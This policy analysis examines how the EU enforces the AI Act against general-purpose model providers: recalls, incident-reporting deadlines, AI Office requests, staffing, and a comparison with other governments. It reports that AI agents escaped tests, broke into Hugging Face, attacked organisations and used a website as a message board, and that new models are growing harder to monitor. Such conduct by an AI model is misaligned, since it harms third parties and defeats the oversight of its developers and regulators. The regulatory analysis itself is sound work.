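The worry about compliance costs in the American debate also applies to the EU, because rules that drove some model makers out of business would increase dependence on the rest. If two firms each choose one of ten models at random, they have a 10% chance of choosing the same one. If compliance costs removed two of the models, that chance would rise to 12.5%, and the remaining models would have to fail 20% less often to keep the two firms' risk of failing together unchanged.

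The Act tries to avoid this by reserving the heaviest duties for the upper tier and allowing simpler compliance for small companies. Teichmann argues that adjusting duties to a company's size keeps the rules from favouring the biggest, but he offers no data on costs. The little evidence available is only weakly reassuring. Small European developers have signed the Code, which suggests that they consider it manageable, though many signatories make no upper-tier model. Companies have held back somewhat more releases in the EU than in Britain, but such delays don't show that the rules are driving companies out of business. The cost of training a leading model probably keeps out far more competitors than the paperwork does.

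Open-weight models protect users against a sudden shutdown, but Meyers and colleagues worry that the Act may discourage companies from publishing weights. Many "open" models come with restrictions that may disqualify them from the open-source exemption, and a developer can't easily monitor what people do with downloaded copies. The worry is plausible for the upper tier, where providers must keep watching for systemic risks. Lower-tier providers have no such duty and can gain the exemption by choosing a less restrictive licence. The Code also gives developers a reason to publish weights, because its security duties for a model end once the weights are public.

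### When a recall causes the failure

A recall is the clearest example of regulation causing the harm it is meant to prevent, since every European product that uses the hosted model would lose access to it. A provider could also cut off access without an order from the Commission, because signatories to the Code promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks are no longer acceptable. Downloaded copies would keep running, so a recall would most affect customers of the hosted version and might not stop the people most determined to misuse the model.

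The Commission has had its power of recall only since August 2026, so there is little experience with it. The nearest evidence is the American order in June, which showed how fast such a measure takes effect. Judging by the headline of Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026), the Commission was then warning about another government's restrictions rather than imposing its own.

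But the Commission can try milder measures before a recall, and leaving a dangerous model in place may be worse than recalling it. Whether the Commission should give customers time to switch depends on how quickly the fault does harm. Suppose a thousand hospitals use a model with an error that injures patients every day. Switching the model off at once would injure 30 patients in the confusion, while switching it off after ten days' notice would injure five. If the error injures two patients a day, waiting leads to 25 injuries in all and is the better choice. If it injures four a day, waiting leads to 45, and the Commission should act immediately.

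Nothing in Article 93 appears to prevent the Commission from ordering a recall with a delayed deadline. To set a sensible deadline, it would need to know which hospitals used the model and how long each needed to replace it. The monthly reports that Röttger and colleagues propose would give it only the number of people who had used the model.

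## Whether authorities learn of failures and act in time

The European Commission can order a provider to repair or recall a faulty model, but first it has to find out about the fault. In its first four months of enforcement, up to 6 December 2026, it questioned more than 30 companies and warned publicly that it could recall models, but announced no formal proceedings, orders or fines. Most of its safety questions followed incidents in which AI agents attacked or misused other organisations' computers. None of these incidents involved one model's mistake spreading to the products built on it, so how the Commission would handle such a mistake is still untested.

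### How Brussels heard about the incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had attacked three organisations during tests. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

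Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office. They argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. It is unclear whether the report came before or after the blog post. If it came after, Benifei's complaint is about slow reporting. Otherwise, the AI Office knew and Parliament did not, which is a less serious problem and easier to solve.

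The timing of a second report is just as uncertain. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. According to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission told Reuters two days later that the company had filed an incident report about this. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks.

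The longest deadline for reporting an incident under the Code of Practice is 15 days from when the provider learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned of the incident on 10 August, its report would have been due by 25 August at the latest. It is also debatable whether taking over a website's pages is serious enough for the reporting duty to apply.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, contradicts the Reuters account, saying that OpenAI did not report the website incident. Reuters may be counting an informal notice that Euractiv leaves out.

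In a third case covered by the same article, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software, in May. Independent security researchers revealed this on 11 September, about four months later. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for a security flaw to exploit.

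If OpenAI is right, it may have had nothing to report. But the Act is vague about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and the provider is the first to judge. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, since the one incident it clearly reported was the worst. On 16 September the company disclosed further cases of models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal system for reporting incidents faster.

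Besides its channel for downstream providers, the AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with model providers, according to the European Commission. An employee could use it to report an incident that they thought the company had wrongly dismissed as minor.

The Office would probably take longer to learn of a shared mistake than of any of these incidents. The owner of a website full of strange messages knows that something is wrong. But a hospital that finds the wrong drug name in a patient's notes may blame the doctor who dictated them, and has little reason to suspect that 999 other hospitals have the same problem.

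### What the Commission asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that they were less simple than that. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

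Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests two days later in an interview for the Euractiv article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. They included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

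The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen did not say which ones or how many. It asked how the developers stopped people, or AI, from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of a model after release.

The question about monitoring is the most likely to reveal a shared mistake, if the company looks for ordinary errors as well as misuse. None of the published questions covers which services depend on a model or how much notice its provider would give before switching it off.

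Virkkunen said that some companies had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In October she said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had now received binding requests, according to a news agency report in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The AI Office had first found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

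In November, four months after OpenAI's first disclosure, the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission still wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

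### The threat of a recall

At the Commission's daily press briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked Regnier about OpenAI's agents. He replied that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen, who takes the quotations from the news agency AFP, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

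He considers a recall unlikely but advises companies to plan separately for the risk that a model becomes unavailable in the EU. They would have trouble judging that risk because the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available there.

By then the EU had started to examine some models itself. Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners three months earlier. It is not clear when ENISA's access began or whether the companies gave it voluntarily.

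On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

An investigation would be legally difficult because the Act exempts research and the attacks happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers had doubted this in October. The exemption seems easier to defend for an unreleased model than for one on sale, since a provider must keep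 assessing the risks of a model it sells.

If a model garbled drug names in finished dictation tools used in hospitals, the provider could hardly call that research, but it could still argue that the mistake is not a systemic risk.

### How fast is fast enough

The best precedent for enforcing the AI Act is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but argues that they were still useful because they made platforms take the law more seriously. If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter, its pace will be similar.

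That pace would be much too slow for some failures. About four and a half months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Bloomberg reported that proceedings were near. Suppose an error in a model injures a total of two patients a day across a thousand hospitals. Ten patients are hurt if the provider corrects the error after five days, but 270 are hurt if it disputes the error and waits 135 days for an order.

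The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission. The attack on Hugging Face was over before officials began asking questions, so a slow investigation did not prolong it. The Commission has emergency measures for continuing dangers, though it is not yet known to have used them. Most providers would also correct a known error without waiting for an order. The Commission's speed matters most when a provider doesn't know about the harm, or knows about it but denies that its model is responsible.

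### Thirty-six staff

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers a single unit and the second covers all supervision of these models. But Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, even though it cannot compel companies to do anything.

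The Office can also draw on the scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had held its first meeting by early August. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. But panel members are advisers and cannot replace permanent staff. Christoph adds that few independent people anywhere are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models. The Digital Omnibus has also increased the Office's workload by giving it sole supervision of products that a company builds on its own model.

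The staff need to be able to check a doubtful claim, though they do not need to repeat every test a provider has run. For example, a provider might estimate a model's training compute at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission allows estimates to be off by 30%, so the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. To find out whether the model exceeds it, somebody at the Office would have to go through the training records.

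In November several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in an open letter to EU leaders. Uuk reports that they argued that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Pour Demain was one of the organisations behind the letter, so the letter and the staffing report are not fully independent.

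National authorities, which supervise most products that other companies build on the models, are further behind. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, Yicai reports, citing a European Parliament briefing. The AI Office could question a model's maker about an error in dictation tools, but in many countries it might have had trouble finding the official responsible for the tools.

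### Talking first

Shortly before enforcement began, the European Commission wrote that its technical dialogues with providers, its preferred first step, would continue and, if anything, intensify.

Regulators have good reasons to talk to providers first. Engineers may describe a problem more openly if they are not preparing for a lawsuit, and a provider that wants to fix a fault can do so sooner if nobody has to prove a breach. A small office also cannot turn every question into a legal case.

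But dialogue depends on the provider's willingness to share what it knows. The AI Office concluded that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily were not enough. Informal answers also carry less legal risk, since the Commission can fine a provider for giving false or incomplete answers to a formal request. By sparing companies it was already in close contact with, the Commission may at first have demanded too little from some of the most important developers.

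The Commission does not publish its talks with providers, so outsiders can't tell whether they lead providers to correct faults or only to give vague assurances. Christoph warns that if dialogue produces only assurances, companies will conclude that the Office is unwilling to confront them. The open letter asks the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

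### Six governments compared

The table compares the authorities' powers over companies that make general-purpose models. It leaves out rules for particular sectors, such as those for banks' critical suppliers.

| | Power to demand information | Access before release | Deadline for reporting an incident | Strongest sanction | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, including weights and source code | No routine testing; the provider's report is normally due by release | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Recall, or a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests to more than 30 companies; no announced order or fine |
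| UK | None specific to models | Yes, if the company agrees | None | None specific to models | Tests by the AI Security Institute |
| California | Only the documents and reports the law requires | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | Unclear |
| New York | Only the documents and reports the law requires, plus registration | None | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None, as the law starts on 1 January 2027 |
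| US federal government | None specific to models | Yes, if the company agrees | None | An export-control order | Order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models |
| China | Yes, through the safety assessment and filing | The company tests its own service and, in practice, waits for its filing | None specific to ordinary faults | Suspending or blocking a service | Action against more than 14,000 AI products in a 2026 campaign |

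The EU has the widest legal powers, but the US government has taken the most drastic action against a leading model. The American order was fast partly because the government did not have to hear from the company first or consider its customers, so acting faster is not always better.

Britain and the US can examine models before anyone depends on them, when faults are easiest to correct, but only while their developers cooperate. The EU can require access, but if its evaluators find a serious fault six months after release, a thousand hospitals may already be using the model.

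China has used its powers against far more products than anyone else, but its campaign is probably better evidence of how the authorities police unregistered products than of whether they find faults in registered ones.

Short reporting deadlines help only if the law covers the incident. Fatal errors in medical records would probably fall outside New York's 72-hour rule, whereas the EU's Code gives upper-tier providers ten days to report a death.

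It is too early to judge most of these arrangements. New York's law has not taken effect. California's has been in force for 11 months, but it is unclear whether it has led to any penalty. It is hard to conclude much from the EU's four months without a fine, given how long its cases against online platforms took. The EU's handling of incident reports would be easier to judge if, for each incident, the Commission published the dates when the provider learned of it, the provider reported it and the AI Office first responded.
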